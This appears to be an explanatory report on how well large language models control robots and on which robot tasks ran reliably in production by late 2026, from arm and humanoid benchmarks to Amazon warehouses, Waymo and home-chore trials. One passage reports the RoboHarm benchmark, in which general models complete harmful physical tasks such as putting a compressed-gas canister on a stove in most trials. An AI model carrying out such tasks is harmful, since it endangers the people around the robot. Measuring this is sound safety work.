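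Some designs also let people intervene while the robot works. MolmoAct, an earlier model from the same group, displays its planned path, which a user can redraw. Hi Robot, a hierarchical system built on Physical Intelligence's π0, accepts spoken-style corrections in the middle of a task and turns them into new instructions for the policy. Correcting the robot this way is much quicker than retraining, but it works only for mistakes that a different path or instruction can fix. If the policy receives the correct instruction to hold a plate by the rim and the robot still drops it, the policy itself needs improvement.

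## How well general language models control robots today

Isola's idea that a software update could put a language model in charge of a million robots works only if the model can operate a robot it wasn't trained to use. The model has to connect to the robot and write programs for it, which is mostly software work. It also has to keep deciding how the robot should move as the scene changes. Models became very good at the software work in the year to June 2026. Their control of movement has improved sharply since September, especially with robot arms, but they are still slow and fail at most of the hardest tasks.

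### Connecting to an unfamiliar robot

Language models were poor at operating robots in 2025. In Butter-Bench, a test the evaluation company Andon Labs published that year, models directed a robot vacuum cleaner on office errands such as delivering butter. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%.

Anthropic first tested how much a model could help people. *Project Fetch* (2025) describes how eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, spent a day in August 2025 trying to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. Four, chosen at random, could use Claude Opus 4.1, while the other four had only the internet and each other. Each team had to connect a laptop to the robot's camera and lidar, write a program to drive the robot, track its position, detect the ball, and finally make the robot fetch the ball by itself.

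Even connecting to the robot was hard. There are several ways to do it, and the team without Claude gave up on the easiest one after reading false claims online. The organisers eventually gave that team a hint. On the four tasks that both teams finished, the team without Claude took 361 minutes and the team with Claude took 181. The gap would probably have been larger without the hint.

In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. The model finished the same four tasks in 9 minutes 35 seconds, and a researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. Less than a year earlier, Opus 4.1 had got stuck on the connection when it worked alone. Opus 4.7 wrote 1,045 lines of code, compared with 10,309 for the team with Claude.

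But neither the teams' programs nor the model's brought the ball back. Opus 4.7 got the robot behind the ball and knocked it towards the start, but its control was too crude to retrieve it. People driving the robot by hand learned to nudge the ball back after some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked. So the robot could do the task, but the earlier programs couldn't correct its push well enough as the ball rolled.

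Project Fetch is good evidence that a model can quickly take over the programming of a commercial robot. It is weaker evidence about robots in general, because this one could already walk and had plenty of online documentation, some of it presumably in the model's training data. The 2025 comparison was also very small, with two teams and a single day.

### Four ways to control a robot

Berman and colleagues tested how well twelve models from several companies could control movement itself. They began with three toy problems: balancing a pendulum, making a simple machine hop, and playing TwinFlipper, a pinball game they devised so that it could not have been in any model's training data. They then had the models control simulated versions of the four-legged Go2, the humanoid G1 and the Franka arm, and ran some of the tests on a real Go2.

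The models controlled these machines in four ways:

- In direct control, the model chose each motor command itself or, with the arm, each small movement of the hand.
- In programmatic control, it wrote a Python program that then ran the motors without it.
- In policy control, it gave commands to a network that somebody had already trained for that robot.
- In reinforcement learning, it designed and trained a network of its own, with up to four hours for each legged robot.

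Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while the model worked out its next command for the toy problems and the legged robots. Otherwise nearly every direct attempt would have failed because the model was too slow. The results therefore show what the models could do if they answered instantly, which they can't do on a real robot. The researchers did not pause the simulator for the arm, since an arm on a fixed base can wait without falling over.

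### What the models could do without a trained policy

Legged robots were difficult to control even with time stopped. The best models kept the Go2 balanced for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stable balance. When setting the motors directly, Claude Opus 4.6 could hold the robot upright but could not make it stand up from lying down. It did better by writing code, but it never got the robot up in trials that started with the robot on its back. No model ever got the humanoid up from the floor, whether by setting the motors directly, writing a program or training a policy.

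The models also rarely finished a task with the arm, even though it doesn't have to balance. After each movement, the model received camera images and readings from the gripper's force sensors, but never the coordinates of the objects. Across 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting the plate on the stove, success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%. Claude Mythos Preview had the highest rate, with 11 successes in 200 trials.

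Such low rates can hide a lot of progress, because the model has to find the object, reach it, line up the gripper, grasp, carry and place, and failing at any step fails the task. If a task had five stages and each worked 56% of the time, the whole task would work about 5.5% of the time. Raising each stage to 80% would lift the total to 33%. So a model can improve for a while with little change in completed tasks, and then appear to improve suddenly. Newer models did reach, touch and grasp objects more often than older ones.

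The newer models also learned more from failure. On TwinFlipper and the pendulum, most models did about equally badly on their first attempt, but the newer ones did better on retries. That helps a robot that can safely try again, but it helps much less if the robot's first attempt breaks a plate it is handling.

### What a trained policy adds, and what overriding it costs

Results improved greatly when a trained policy handled the movement. For the Go2, the model sent only a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate, and a walking policy controlled the legs. Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 across eleven tasks, which included finding a marked table, searching for a hidden ball and returning home from memory. Models did well on simple routes but badly when they had to remember a layout or plan a whole route in advance. On an easy L-shaped corridor, they learned the right sequence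 of commands after a few practice runs. On a harder course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 finished once, even after 20 practice runs.

For the arm, the VLA MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. This raised every model's success well above direct control, but every model still did substantially worse than MolmoAct alone. On familiar tasks MolmoAct was usually right, and each unnecessary correction risked spoiling a good attempt. Mythos Preview, the best model at direct control, did worse here than the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overrode MolmoAct too often.

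By contrast, on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all, several language models got further than the policy alone, and Mythos Preview was the only one to complete a significant share. The test was small, with 36 trials per model, but it shows why a simple rule such as "always trust the policy" would not work. A good supervisor needs to detect when the policy is about to fail, and the older models followed MolmoAct about as often when it was failing as when it was succeeding.

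| Simulated robot and task | What the model controlled | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Go2, keeping its balance | Motors, directly or through code | Nearly two seconds |
| G1, getting up from the floor | Motors, code or a policy it trained | No successes |
| Arm, 40 kitchen tasks | Each movement of the hand | 5.5% of trials |
| Arm, ten of those tasks | Each movement of the hand, with a cursor | 32% of trials |
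| Go2, eleven navigation tasks | Speed and direction of a walking policy | 54 points out of 100 |

These gains from using a policy only partly support the claim that a general model can operate a robot it was not trained for, because the policies were trained for the Go2 and the Franka arm even though the language model was not. Somebody would still have to supply a policy for a new type of robot.

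### How models lose their way

The cursor was a small red X on the view from the gripper's camera. The model could move it to any point to find out which object was there and how far away it was. On a subset of ten kitchen tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% (3 of 50 trials) to 32% (16 of 50). Giving the models a coloured map of distances in the scene barely helped. They seem to have needed one precise measurement at the right moment and to have had trouble reading it from a picture.

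A compass, which reported the robot's heading in degrees, had a similar effect on navigation and helped every model. Both tools are easy to provide, so a test without them can seriously underestimate what a model would do if a competent engineer set it up. This is a reason not to treat the 5.5% figure as a measure of how safe it was to connect a model to an arm.

Poor orientation led to mistakes on the real Go2. In one run, Opus 4.6 treated a small bin as out of the way because it appeared to the left of a crosshair on the image. The bin was directly in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast steered the robot towards its target's reflection in a glass door until the researchers stopped it.

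The researchers also asked models to walk the robot once around the office corridors using only its camera. Every model failed, whatever extra help it had. Some failed to detect that the robot had reached a turn and walked it past the opening. Others treated the robot as already in a corridor when it wasn't, turned it again, and ended up walking it back the way it had come.

Poor use of memory may be part of the reason. In the arm tests, the researchers deleted most of the record of each attempt, leaving the first ten turns and the most recent six or twelve. Only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse, so most of the models had apparently made little use of the longer record. That record matters much more for working out which corridor the robot is in than for reaching for a plate. The office runs were few and informal, though, and used models now well behind the best.

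### Why delay matters

Berman and colleagues estimate that a legged robot needs about 83 commands a second to stay balanced. Without extended reasoning, the models they tested produced one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so they would need to be roughly 200 to 400 times faster.

A walking policy keeps a robot balanced but does not steer it. A robot walking at one metre a second covers 2.5 to 5 metres between the model's decisions. In Project Fetch, the team with Claude told its robot to walk at that speed for five seconds, forgetting that the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off. This was a human mistake, but a model that checks the camera every five seconds would also leave the robot walking without visual guidance between checks.

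Designers can have the robot walk half a metre and stop until the next command arrives, but with a five-second wait each time, a ten-metre walk would take nearly two minutes. At high reasoning settings, typical replies took 15 to 60 seconds, and the extra reasoning rarely improved the results, although Mythos Preview did navigate better with it.

A robot arm above a still table can stop while the model decides what to do, but stopping doesn't help when the object itself is moving. A beach ball keeps rolling while the model decides how to push it, which is one plausible reason ball retrieval was harder than all the earlier tasks. The model can avoid these pauses by writing a program, which runs at full speed once finished, but the model has to anticipate what could go wrong before the program runs.

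### The autumn 2026 models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, two months after Anthropic published its tests, and people soon connected it to robots. In one popular video, it painted a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a robot arm costing about $150. Isola sees demonstrations by Robocurve and Waddle Labs, another company working on agents that control robots, as tantalising evidence that the old limits are easing. But a video may show the best of many attempts, so repeated trials are more useful evidence.

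Robocurve, a start-up in San Francisco, runs such trials on real robots. Y Combinator's *Robocurve* reports that Claude Fable 5 could do simple tasks with a pair of arms and sometimes outperformed MolmoAct2, the successor to the VLA in Anthropic's tests. The Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 reports in *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra later put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The block can be several centimetres off and still land in the bowl, while the puzzle piece needs accurate positioning and a controlled push.

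According to the same article, Astra usually controlled arms by choosing where the hand should go, and ordinary software calculated the joint angles. When someone had it control a four-legged robot's walk directly at 50 commands a second, the run lasted five seconds because the model could not keep up. So the newer models have not removed the delay that Berman and colleagues measured.

A Robocurve benchmark called RoboHarm compared general models with a dedicated one, MolmoAct2, on five harmful tasks, such as putting a canister of compressed gas on a stove. Each task was attempted 20 times. *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, gives completion rates of around 60% for GPT-6 Astra, 34% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 6% for MolmoAct2. Fable's figure understates its skill, because it refused a fifth of the requests. General models should have an advantage on unusual tasks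 like these, and both outperformed MolmoAct2, though a policy trained on those exact actions might do much better than MolmoAct2 did.

### Steering by sight against writing code

*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared ways of using GPT-6 Astra to control a real two-armed robot at Toloka, a company that supplies data for training AI. The model worked through the robot's existing controller, which accepted positions or speeds for each hand. In the easier test, the robot had to put one object in one container. In the harder test, it had to choose the right object from three and the right container from two. Each test had 20 scenes.

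When Astra wrote a program to find the objects and plan the movements, the robot succeeded in 60% of the easy scenes and 30% of the hard ones. Its success rate in the hard scenes rose to 90% when Astra chose the movements itself from the camera images. The program usually identified the right object, but it failed on awkward shapes such as clamps because nobody had planned for them. A model that uses camera images to choose movements can adjust the robot's grip to the object in front of it.

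Astra did worst when it picked from a fixed set of movements using only written descriptions, succeeding in 25% of the easy scenes. This was the most abstract of the three interfaces, so the result suggests that the input the model receives matters as much as how simple its commands are.

In July, Anthropic's models had finished at most 5.5% of tasks by choosing the hand's movements. The jump to 90% is too large to dismiss, but it is not a like-for-like comparison because the tasks, robot and camera data all differed, and Toloka's tasks were fairly simple. The higher success rate also came with delays and a cost of about $5 per attempt, which would be far too much for most packing jobs.

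Code may do better when the model has good parts to build from. According to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks*, a coding agent called CaP-Agent0 matched or beat human-written programs on four of seven robot tasks, using only basic operations and none of the convenient functions that engineers usually prepare. A model can also combine the approaches by writing code for predictable movements and steering by sight when something unexpected happens.

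### The strongest models on harder tasks

XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, has tested successive models on the same 16 tasks with real two-armed robots. It runs each task 30 times and has people label failed grasps and collisions. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of trials. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% (量子位, *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型*, 2026). The newer model tied a knot and also spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 attempts. This is the clearest evidence of improvement because the robots and tasks stayed the same.

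A simulated test in November again used the Unitree G1, the humanoid that no model could get to stand up in July. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten tasks, from playing a toy piano to loading a dishwasher. Each model got five practice attempts at each task and kept only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

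GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 trials, Claude Fable 5.2 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol 41. Astra made no mistakes on the piano, the abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation trial. This is much better than July's results, though getting up from the floor was not one of the tasks. The models put a total of only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 trials, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

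GPT-6.2 Astra failed at laundry on the simulated humanoid in the same month that it spread out a T-shirt with XDOF's real arms. The tasks differ, and simulated cloth may behave oddly, but the contrast fits Anthropic's finding that scores depend heavily on the robot's body and controls. A single score for "robot skill" can hide most of this variation.

| Test | Robot | Model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
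| Robocurve, block in a bowl | Real arm | GPT-6 Astra | 19 of 20 |
| Robocurve, puzzle piece | Real arm | GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 20 |
| Toropov, choosing among objects | Real, two arms | GPT-6 Astra | 90% |
| XDOF, 16 tasks | Real, two arms | GPT-6 Astra | 19.6% |
| XDOF, 16 tasks | Real, two arms | GPT-6.2 Astra | 41.2% |
| Artificial Analysis, ten tasks | Simulated humanoid | GPT-6.2 Astra | 61% |
| Artificial Analysis, ten tasks | Simulated humanoid | Claude Fable 5.2 | 43% |

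*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the evaluation company Playground, reports that the best language model fully completes about one in ten of the hardest real tasks on the RoboDojo-RC benchmark. Counting failed attempts, each completed task takes around 30 minutes and costs around $115 in model use, which works out to about three minutes and $12 per attempt.

Playground also combines many benchmarks into one index, in which each 400-point gain multiplies a system's odds of outscoring a rival by ten. π0 led the index in October 2024. Over the next two years, the odds that the newest leader would outscore π0 doubled roughly every five months. Since September, they have doubled about every five weeks. Playground calculates that if this faster pace continued for another year, the top system would finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks, compared with about a quarter at the slower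 pace. The faster forecast is based on very little data. Two releases, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, added 281 points in eight days, which alone multiplied the odds by five.

Roboticists disagree about whether one large model could both reason and control movement. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, quotes Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich, who thinks it could do both very well. Zeyu Shen of Princeton replies that Astra is too slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes. It is also too big to run on a robot, so a robot would still need a small model in case its connection failed. Both could be right if the large model does slow work on a table and a smaller policy handles moving objects. Some researchers already combine the two, and GPT-6 Astra working with the policy π0.5 succeeded in 48% of trials on part of the RoboDojo benchmark, according to Le Fil Robotique's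 *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026).

### Whether these models are still untrained for robots

The case for robot-use agents is strongest if models get better at controlling robots simply by becoming more capable in general. Ilie and colleagues wrote in June that Claude's gains in Project Fetch had not come from any concerted effort to improve it at robotics. That kind of effort may now explain part of the leading models' skill with robots. Playground compared 21 language models and found that those better at coding were usually better with robots too, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But GPT-6.2 Astra's robotics rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, which means about nine times the predicted odds of winning a comparison, and Fable 5.2's is 190 points higher. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is close to the prediction.

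Playground believes that some AI companies are now training their models specifically for robot use, though it accepts that public results cannot show this. Another explanation is better spatial reasoning. Williams notes that GPT-6 Astra was unusually good at building 3D computer models when it came out, which is partly why people tried it on robots.

If the companies did train on robots, the term "general model" could be misleading. Several tests use the same equipment. XDOF and RoboHarm both use YAM arms, and Anthropic and Artificial Analysis both use the G1. A model could do well on these popular machines because its training included them, and then do badly on an unusual farm robot. This training would still matter to somebody worried about connected robots, because it could improve a model's control of every robot of a common type at once, but there would be less reason to expect the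 same skill on every internet-connected robot.

### What result would settle the question

The best test would use a robot that could not have appeared in any model's training data. A laboratory could build an arm with unusual proportions, keep its design secret until the models had been trained, and give them only a short manual and the maker's basic controller. The experiment at King Abdullah University came close to this with its newly designed limb, but its tasks involved only finding and approaching objects. The test would need tasks that depend on contact, such as seating the puzzle piece or loading the dishwasher, and at least one with a moving object. It would also have to run in real time, without pausing while the model computed its next action.

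Two comparisons would make the result much easier to interpret. In the first, the same model would attempt the same tasks with a common arm, and any drop in performance on the secret arm would show how much the model relied on familiarity. In the second, a policy that engineers had trained for the secret arm would attempt the same tasks. If the general model came close to that policy's success rate and speed without practicing on the arm, the claim would be hard to deny. If it succeeded only after hours of practice, or only when given a trained policy, new robots would still need the slow engineering that Isola expects language models to avoid.

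A success rate measured over a few trials is imprecise. A robot that succeeds in 19 of 20 attempts could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in a hundred attempts, a tester would need to see about 300 successes in a row.

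## Which tasks robots already do reliably

A robot working at 500 picks an hour can make 300 successful picks in a row in 36 minutes. Few laboratories run that many trials, so the best evidence about reliability comes from robots at work.

Companies publish very different kinds of evidence about what their robots can do. A demonstration shows that a robot did something at least once, in conditions the company chose. In a pilot, a customer tries a few robots on real work, usually with the maker's engineers nearby and no commitment to keep the machines. In production, a customer pays for the work day after day and depends on it. People may still be watching a production robot, so the amount of supervision needs checking separately.

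| Task | Stage in late 2026 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Welding, painting and loading with fixed arms | Production for decades | Set up the arms, maintain them and clear faults |
| Moving shelves and carts in warehouses | Production on a very large scale | Clear spills and stalled robots, and pick most of the goods |
| Lifting parcels off a conveyor | Production | Deal with failed picks |
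| Driving taxis in mapped cities | Production | Answer the cars' questions and rescue stuck ones |
| Storing and picking single products | Early production | Take the items the robot refuses or drops |
| Carrying totes with a humanoid | Production in small numbers | Supervise from outside a barrier |
| Loading and unloading on electronics lines | Between pilot and production | Set up each workstation and check results |
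| Tidying, bed-making and folding in unfamiliar homes | Company test | Finish or redo nearly half the jobs |

### Why 99% may not be enough

As in the kitchen tests, one failed step can spoil a whole job. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p and failures are independent, the chance of finishing is

P = pⁿ.

A robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time will finish a 20-step job 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). To finish 99% of these jobs, it would need to succeed at each step 99.95% of the time.

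A supermarket robot shows the same effect. In *From Pixels to Shelf* (2025), a wheeled robot with an arm attempted 70 shelf-stocking tasks of about ten objects each. It handled more than 98% of the 724 objects correctly but completed only 87% of the tasks. For a success rate of exactly 98% per object, the formula predicts that 82% of tasks will be completed. The robot did better because its success rate per object was a little higher and because some tasks included several failures. Eight of the nine unsuccessful tasks were partial failures, and one needed a person.

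The formula also helps in judging videos. Figure filmed its Helix 02 humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions over four minutes, but according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*, the company gave no error rate or number of attempts. A robot that succeeded at each action 95% of the time would complete all 61 in about 4% of attempts, so filming one clean run would take about 23 attempts on average. Nothing suggests that Figure repeated the task and showed only a successful run, but viewers can't rule it out from the video alone.

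Retries make a long task much more reliable. If the robot detects each failure and gets one more attempt with the same 99% chance, only one step in 10,000 fails twice, and all twenty steps succeed 99.8% of the time. This works only when the first failure leaves everything intact. Amazon's *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) distinguishes failures in this way. An item left undamaged in its container is a minor problem, because the robot can reach for it again. An item on the floor may need a person to remove it or may get in the way of other robots, and picking up two items at once causes errors later in the process.

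### How often a person has to step in

The intervention rate is how often a person must correct, restart or rescue a robot, per hour or per task. It largely determines how many robots one person can look after:

robots per person = 60 ÷ (interventions per hour × minutes per intervention).

Take a robot making 500 picks an hour, and suppose every failure needs two minutes of somebody's time.

| Success per pick | Failures an hour | Robots per person |
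|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25 | 1.2 |
| 99% | 5 | 6 |
| 99.9% | One every two hours | 60 |

Raising the success rate from 99% to 99.9% cuts the labour tenfold. These figures are upper limits, since they assume that the person is always busy and no two robots fail at once. But a robot that recovers from four in five failures by itself would need only a fifth as many interventions.

Tests often leave out the work of clearing up after a robot's mistakes. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) tested a vision-language-action model on packing 30 randomly piled bags into boxes, one at a time. The robot had a minute for each bag, and the researchers then removed that bag whether or not the attempt had worked. Common failures included grabbing several bags, dropping one outside the box and not pushing a bag fully in. Removing the bag is a reasonable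 way to measure skill, because one mistake can't spoil the next attempt, but on a working line somebody would have to remove it.

If a remote operator takes over a robot for three minutes in an hour, a bystander may not notice the intervention, and the company can still report that the robot finished every job. New Market Pitch, a firm that sells market reports, lists humanoid deployments up to April 2026 in its *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker* and finds that remote control is more common than companies publicly acknowledge. The humanoid maker 1X hires people to operate its NEO home robots remotely, and operators mostly controlled Sanctuary AI's robot during its pilot at the car-parts company Magna.

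Teleoperation is useful for tasks such as rescuing a stuck robot and recording demonstrations for training. It is misleading only when a company counts the operator's successes as the robot's. A company could avoid this by publishing the robot's success rate alongside the share of its working time spent under remote control.

### Fixed arms and warehouse transport

Fixed industrial arms have the longest record of repeated commercial work. They weld car bodies, spray paint and load other machines, often for years at a time. Much of their reliability comes from the factory around them. Clamps hold each part in the same position, so an arm can usually do its job by repeating a programmed path.

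Robots also move goods reliably in warehouses. Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva in 2012 for a machine that slides under a shelf, lifts it and carries it to a worker. The later Hercules model can lift about 567 kg. These robots drive on restricted floors, use coded markers to track their position, and never have to grip a product. In mid-2025, Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot in a network of more than 300 facilities.

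Most of those machines only move things. Amazon robotics vice-president Scott Dresser said in October 2026 that the company had only a few thousand arms that handle products or packages directly, according to 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). Amazon expects that number to more than double during 2026. The company also says robots play a role in 75% of its orders. As btw.media's *Amazon Robotics at one million machines* points out, that role may be bringing the shelf to a person who picks, checks and packs the item.

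Even mature transport robots need people to deal with problems on the floor, and a 2019 MIT project with Amazon described fallen products, spills, dirty floor markers and broken-down machines. To enter safely, staff sometimes had to close an area much larger than the obstruction, which held up other robots and left workers idle. When a thousand robots share a floor, one failure can therefore waste far more time than it takes to pick up a fallen product.

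### Handling parcels and single products

Robin, an Amazon arm that lifts parcels off a conveyor with suction cups, is probably the best-documented case of a robot handling jumbled objects in production. By 2024 it had made three billion picks. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023) describes a model trained on past picks to predict which parcel, and which spot on it, the arm would lift most reliably. Over about 1.16 million picks per method, the best hand-written rule succeeded 92.28% of the time and the best learned method 93.73%, which is nearly a fifth fewer failures. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) reports another 20% reduction in failures over two million picks in test stations that resemble Robin's.

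Individual products are harder for robots to handle than parcels, which have labels and fairly predictable surfaces. Amazon's fabric shelves make the task harder still. *Vulcan Pick* describes bins with elastic bands across the front, a lip along the bottom and a metal frame that blocks part of the opening. Inside, products are stacked or hidden behind each other. Amazon built one robot, Vulcan Stow, to put products into these bins and another, Vulcan Pick, to take them out.

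The stowing robot worked nearly as fast as people. In March 2025 it stored 224 items an hour, against 243 for workers on the same floor. Human observers also classified 100,000 of its attempts for *Stow* (2025):

- 85.9% succeeded.
- 9.3% failed harmlessly, with the item still in the gripper for another try.
- 4.8% left a defect, most often an item on the floor.

At 224 stored items an hour, those rates imply about 13 defects an hour. The robot damaged products in only 0.24% of attempts, but Amazon's researchers consider even that much damage costly. They want defects to fall much faster than harmless failures as the system grows, because harmless failures only lose time.

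The robot's method explains some of these numbers. A person moves the elastic band and the other products with one hand while inserting the new item with the other. Vulcan Stow uses one tool to move the band, a thin metal plank to push products aside, and small conveyors in its gripper to feed the new item in. It succeeded in 91% of attempts when there was already room and 67% when it had to make room. Books caused trouble because their pages folded back against the next item. A soft toy in a plastic bag bent over the edge and slid to the floor because the robot could not feel that it was going the wrong way.

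Picking from the bins was less reliable. Between January and March 2025, Amazon's warehouse software assigned 6,561 requests to Vulcan Pick. The robot tried 5,157 of them and succeeded in 4,690, which is 90.9% of attempts but only 71.5% of requests. It did not try the other 1,404, mostly because it could not find a safe way to reach the item. Declining such requests is sensible, but another robot then has to carry the whole shelf to a human picker, which adds to congestion. The software had also filtered out unsuitable items before assigning requests, so 71.5% overstates the share of ordinary orders the robot could have filled.

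These figures come from early in the deployment, and Vulcan may have improved since. Amazon says Vulcan can handle about three quarters of the products it sells, but that figure doesn't measure how reliably it handles them. The company expects to use Vulcan more widely in 2027. Amazon's newest model, FAR-1, already runs on about 500 of its robots, or about one in 2,000 of the fleet, but we can't tell from that number how often they finish a job or need help.

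Amazon also abandons some of the systems it announces. In October 2025 it presented Blue Jay, which coordinates several robotic arms at one station. According to a note dated four months later in the company's article, Greenawalt's *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (2025), Amazon no longer uses Blue Jay in operations, although it has kept the underlying technology. A launch is therefore weak evidence that a robot will still be in use the next year.

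### Driverless taxis

Waymo gives more than half a million paid rides a week with nobody at the wheel, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). This is the largest public example of robots doing skilled work among people with no training in how to behave around them. The cars drive themselves, though remote staff answer occasional questions.

In more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The analysis is Waymo's own, and "comparable" involves choices about which roads, drivers and crashes to include. But the estimate of human injury crashes would have to be more than five times too high to erase the gap. The record is too short to compare death rates precisely. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the US, so average driving over the same distance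 would involve only about three deaths.

Waymo's safety record covers only the places and conditions where it chose to operate. Cars with an excellent record on normal roads can still drive unsafely where the lanes have been moved. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure.

### Humanoids in factories and warehouses

Agility Robotics' Digit has the strongest record of paid work by a humanoid. It moved more than 100,000 totes, the plastic boxes that hold goods, over about a year at a warehouse that the logistics company GXO runs for the clothing brand Spanx. Agility reported that total, and GXO publicly endorsed it. Toyota's Canadian factory tried three Digits for a year and then signed a commercial agreement for seven, which is better evidence of reliability than any video.

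Humanoid robots still do narrow work, separated from people. At the South Carolina car-parts factory, Digit works two four-hour shifts a day behind plexiglass while an Agility contractor watches. As of April 2026, New Market Pitch had found no US factory where humanoids worked outside a cage or closed-off zone, or without a supervisor on site. Each robot did a single task. These deployments show that a walking robot can do useful work, but not that the work requires legs or a general-purpose design, since fixed arms have worked under similar conditions for decades.

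Figure's robots at BMW are harder to classify. Over 11 months, two of them placed 90,000 sheet-metal parts into welding fixtures with a reported accuracy above 99%, which still allows for up to 900 misplaced parts. Figure reported ten-hour shifts and more than 1,250 hours of operation, which is about 125 shifts, well short of one every weekday over that period. BMW did not make the arrangement permanent, and Fortune accused Figure of exaggerating the robots' role. The robots did work on a production line, but the project looks more like a long pilot than steady production. The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) includes a photograph of humanoids in field tests at BMW's Spartanburg plant in August 2026.

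Short trials in Chinese factories are weaker evidence of endurance. In March 2026, two Xiaomi humanoids fitted nuts on a car assembly line for three hours with a 90.2% success rate. At one attempt every 76 seconds, that is a failure about every 13 minutes. UBTech, another Chinese maker, admitted that its Walker S2 works about half as fast as a person.

Agibot, the largest humanoid maker by shipments, ran a longer test from June 23 to 28, in which eight of its robots loaded, unloaded and moved tablets around the clock at a Longcheer factory in Nanchang. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports the company's claims that the robots positioned items to within a millimetre and separated good products from faulty ones with 100% success. The 100% figure covers inspection, not how often a robot dropped a tablet or stopped. Agibot says its robots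 now do real production work, but it called this run a validation of a prototype, so the run belongs somewhere between a pilot and production.

Agibot needed about four months to get the first workstation running and one to two weeks for each copy. The company had just built its 15,000th humanoid when its supply-chain chief, Zhan Kun, said the main limit on sales was finding commercially worthwhile uses, rather than making robots.

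Sales figures are consistent with this. 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, reports the research firm Counterpoint's breakdown of humanoid shipments by intended use in the first half of 2026. Entertainment, education, research and data collection accounted for more than 60% of shipments, guiding visitors and helping in shops for about 19%, manufacturing for 13% and logistics for 5%. Fewer than one in five humanoids therefore went to factories and warehouses, and some of those were probably for pilots. But the manufacturing and logistics shares had risen, and the market as a whole was growing very fast.

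### Chores in unfamiliar homes

Homes are difficult for robots because no two are alike. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) argues that the biggest challenge in robotics is doing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects, rather than agility or dexterity. In September 2026, Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test this with humanoids running its new model, Helix 2.5.

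Figure tested robots in 30 homes, where they had to put away 13 to 15 toys, make a bed, or fold towels and put them in a basket. The robots had learned these tasks elsewhere, but Figure had collected no data in the homes and did no further training for them. According to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a robot got no credit for an unfinished job, so it failed if it left out one toy. It also failed if a person had to intervene for safety.

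Helix 2.5 succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) adds that the assessment was blind and that Helix 2.5 matched the success rate its predecessor reached at a single site where Figure had already gathered data. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), also posted four hours of footage. This is far better evidence than the dishwasher video, even though Figure ran the test itself.

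The same model without Index, Figure's large collection of data on human behaviour, succeeded only 9% of the time. Both versions had the same design and task training, so the human data clearly helped a lot. However, the version without Index started from random settings, whereas Figure built its previous model on an existing vision-language model. A comparison with that approach might have shown a smaller gap, so 9% is probably too low an estimate of what a good home robot could do without Index.

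A robot that completes 56% of whole jobs must succeed much more often at each step. If it tidied living rooms at that average rate, it would have to handle each of 14 toys correctly about 96% of the time. But a household that wanted three chores a day would get all three done on about one day in six. People might still value a robot that leaves one toy on the floor, but they would be less forgiving if it broke something. Figure's results would therefore be more useful if the company counted harmless and harmful failures separately.

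### What the reliable tasks have in common

Most tasks that robots already do well are repetitive. Agibot's first workstation is worth four months of engineers' time because the robot will then repeat the same movement thousands of times, and copies of the workstation take only a week or two. It wouldn't be worth spending that long on a repair that comes up once a year.

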